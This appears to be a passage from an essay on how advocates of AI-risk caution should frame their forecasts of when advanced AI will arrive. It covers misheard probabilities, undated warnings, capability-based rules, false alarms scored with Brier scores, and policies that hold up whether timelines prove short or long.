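Mishearing the forecast can also weaken a listener's belief that the AI is possible after a missed date. A listener who is 90% sure it is possible and hears the 30% correctly gives the date a one-in-three chance of being met if the AI is possible (0.3/0.9). After a miss, this listener should still be 86% sure that the AI is possible (0.6/0.7). A listener who started equally sure but heard a 95% chance of meeting the date if the AI is possible should drop to 31% (0.045/0.145), even though the advocate never made that forecast.

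Putting the likelier outcome first probably helps, as in "Probably not by 2028, but there is about a 30% chance." Spreading the probability over several periods also makes it harder for a headline writer to pick out one year. Ord did this with the forecast Kokotajlo held in early 2026, which gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord imagines a smart policymaker concluding that nobody knows when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six terms away. He thinks this is a much better summary than the median of "4 years", which almost everyone would hear as three to five.

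Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. A range that wide is defensible but hard to use, and officials may pick whichever part suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and makes no preparations. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists common mistakes about forecasts, including ignoring the error bars and treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

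Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also suggested, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, that forecasters write down in advance that people would look back on their scenario as too fast. Unexpected events can slow progress more than they can speed it up, so a story built from the most plausible next steps will tend to be too fast. Forecasters could also publish, before the predicted date, how much a miss should change a reader's mind.

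### Leaving out the date

Adler points out that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't argue that superintelligence will arrive soon or at any particular time. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "easy calls" about where a process will end from "hard calls" about how it gets there, and they count the arrival date as a hard call. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt, but nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

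*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It*, compares the book's position with that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote to warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard could not have added that the first one would be ready to test in six years. The comparison is a good one, although the letter did include a prediction about timing, that physicists could almost certainly produce a nuclear chain reaction in the immediate future.

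A warning that gives no date can't be wrong about the date, but people may still assume one. At least one academic critic has read the book as predicting disaster within ten years. Shariatmadari mentioned Yudkowsky's old forecast about nanotechnology, but fairly added that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

Yudkowsky has also hinted at dates elsewhere. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that in 2017 Yudkowsky bet Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 Yudkowsky tweeted that a child conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which the participant took to mean September 2028. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying "a bunch of wrong stuff". That principle is reasonable, but the bet and the tweet make it harder for him to defend.

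Two other objections to undated warnings are that they can't be tested and are easy to ignore. The first is only partly true, since time alone can't refute such a warning but other evidence can. The claim that advanced AI would be deadly relies on smaller claims, for example that companies can't reliably give a model the goals they intend, and that this problem gets worse as models become more capable. Researchers can test both on existing models, and advocates can say beforehand which results would change their minds. This is especially important because the only decisive test would be to build the advanced AI, which the advocates want to prevent.

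The second objection is strong against a warning that danger will come only "eventually", because such a warning gives people no reason to act now. The best reply is to add a weak timing claim, that the danger could arrive before people have time to prepare. If preparation takes ten years and there is a 10% chance of the danger arriving within ten, people have a reason to start now, even if the most likely date is much later. Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of claim when they write that not knowing when AI is coming differs from "knowing that it's a long way off".

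Engineers in earthquake zones strengthen buildings without knowing when the next earthquake will come. However, they can estimate its probability from long records of past earthquakes, and nobody has such records for superintelligence.

### Acting on what AI can do

A rule can take effect when AI reaches a given capability instead of in a given year. For instance, once a company's model can do AI research without human help, the rule might require outside inspectors to approve the next model before the company trains it. Nobody will have missed a deadline if the capability takes twenty years to arrive. A reply to Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* proposes a similar approach from counter-terrorism, in which agencies monitor threats continuously and agree in advance on alert levels and what to do at each one.

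It is hard to tell when a model has crossed the line. Ord compares general AI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can all see where it begins, but as they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that they can't agree on when they entered it. Officials would have to make that judgment about AI while the model's developer argued that it was still below the line. The developer might also know about the new ability long before outsiders did.

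A legislature might take three years to pass a law. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a thousandfold in that time. The law therefore has to be ready before the capability appears. Someone must persuade legislators to write it while the danger is still hypothetical, and the legislators will ask how soon they need it.

### False alarms and scores

The boy in Woods's parable shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. Fewer come the second day, and nobody comes on the third, when there is a wolf. The villagers have learned much less from the first two days than they think, because if the chance really is 5% each day and the days are independent, both days will be quiet about 90% of the time. Even twenty quiet days in a row would happen 36% of the time.

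Katja Grace, who has run several of the surveys of AI researchers, applies the same reasoning to AI. People have asked her whether safety advocates cried wolf about an earlier GPT model. She knew of nobody who had, and probably said so at once, but she came to think a quick denial was a mistake because it implies that even one false alarm would be shameful. People who see real risks then keep quiet for fear of embarrassing their colleagues. Grace argues that if a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as guarding against one that never comes, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. This is the break-even rule with $g$ equal to 99$c$ and a threshold of 1%.

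The argument needs some care because an alarm also burdens the people who hear it. A shepherd who would lose a hundred times as much from a wolf attack as from a trip up the hill should raise the alarm at a 5% chance of attack. Neighbours who would lose only ten times as much from the attack as from the trip shouldn't come if the chance is below 10%. They would be right to stay in bed, and the shepherd's warnings would be useless even though they were calibrated. Extinction would remove this conflict, since everyone would lose everything, but only for listeners who already believe that extinction is at stake.

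Grace also describes how listeners ought to behave. As long as they overreact to false alarms, an advocate has some reason to save warnings for the most serious dangers. She proposes changing listeners' habits by collecting many predictions from each person or movement and scoring them properly.

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose three out of ten predicted events happen. A forecaster who gave each one 30% scores 0.21, someone who said none would happen scores 0.30, and someone who was certain of all ten scores 0.70. A person counting false alarms would say the first forecaster was wrong seven times, but the Brier score correctly ranks that forecaster above both the complacent one and the alarmist.

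Regular scoring also makes it harder to judge people by a few selected quotations. Garfinkel had to assemble Yudkowsky's record himself for *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, and readers could reasonably wonder what he had left out. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter, which would give critics a much fuller record.

But scoring a forecaster takes many settled questions, and the arrival of superintelligence is a single event. No one could usefully score a prediction of extinction after it came true. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, such as test results and company revenues, but being good at those may not make them good at predicting superintelligence.

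### Policies for short and long timelines

Advocates can also favour policies that would be worth having whether advanced AI is two years away or twenty. Independent testing of new models, legal protection for employees who report dangers, and better security against model theft all seem to qualify.

However, such policies tend to be modest. If superintelligence is two years away, a testing regime may be far too weak, but a measure strong enough for that case, such as a halt to training, is much harder to defend to someone who expects superintelligence in twenty years. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also describes choosing the plan that minimises regret, instead of the one that does the most good, as a common mistake.

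Ord therefore recommends that some people prepare for transformative AI to arrive early and others for it to arrive late. He reckons that a book takes about five years to have a real effect and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The same reasoning supports other slow projects, such as training researchers or founding a new field, although Ord accepts that urgent work has an extra advantage because so few people are doing it now.

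A late arrival could also damage the advocates' reputation. Ord writes that their ideas might have been discredited by 2035, and advises them to be less willing to say things that would look foolish in that case. Some advocates have worried since 2023 that the public would remember the first wave of alarm as silly just when the real danger was beginning. Others expect AI to be so impressive by then that nobody will laugh at people who took it seriously early. They are probably right that AI will impress people, but it may be harder to warn people about a technology that has been useful and mostly harmless for ten years than about one that still seems strange.
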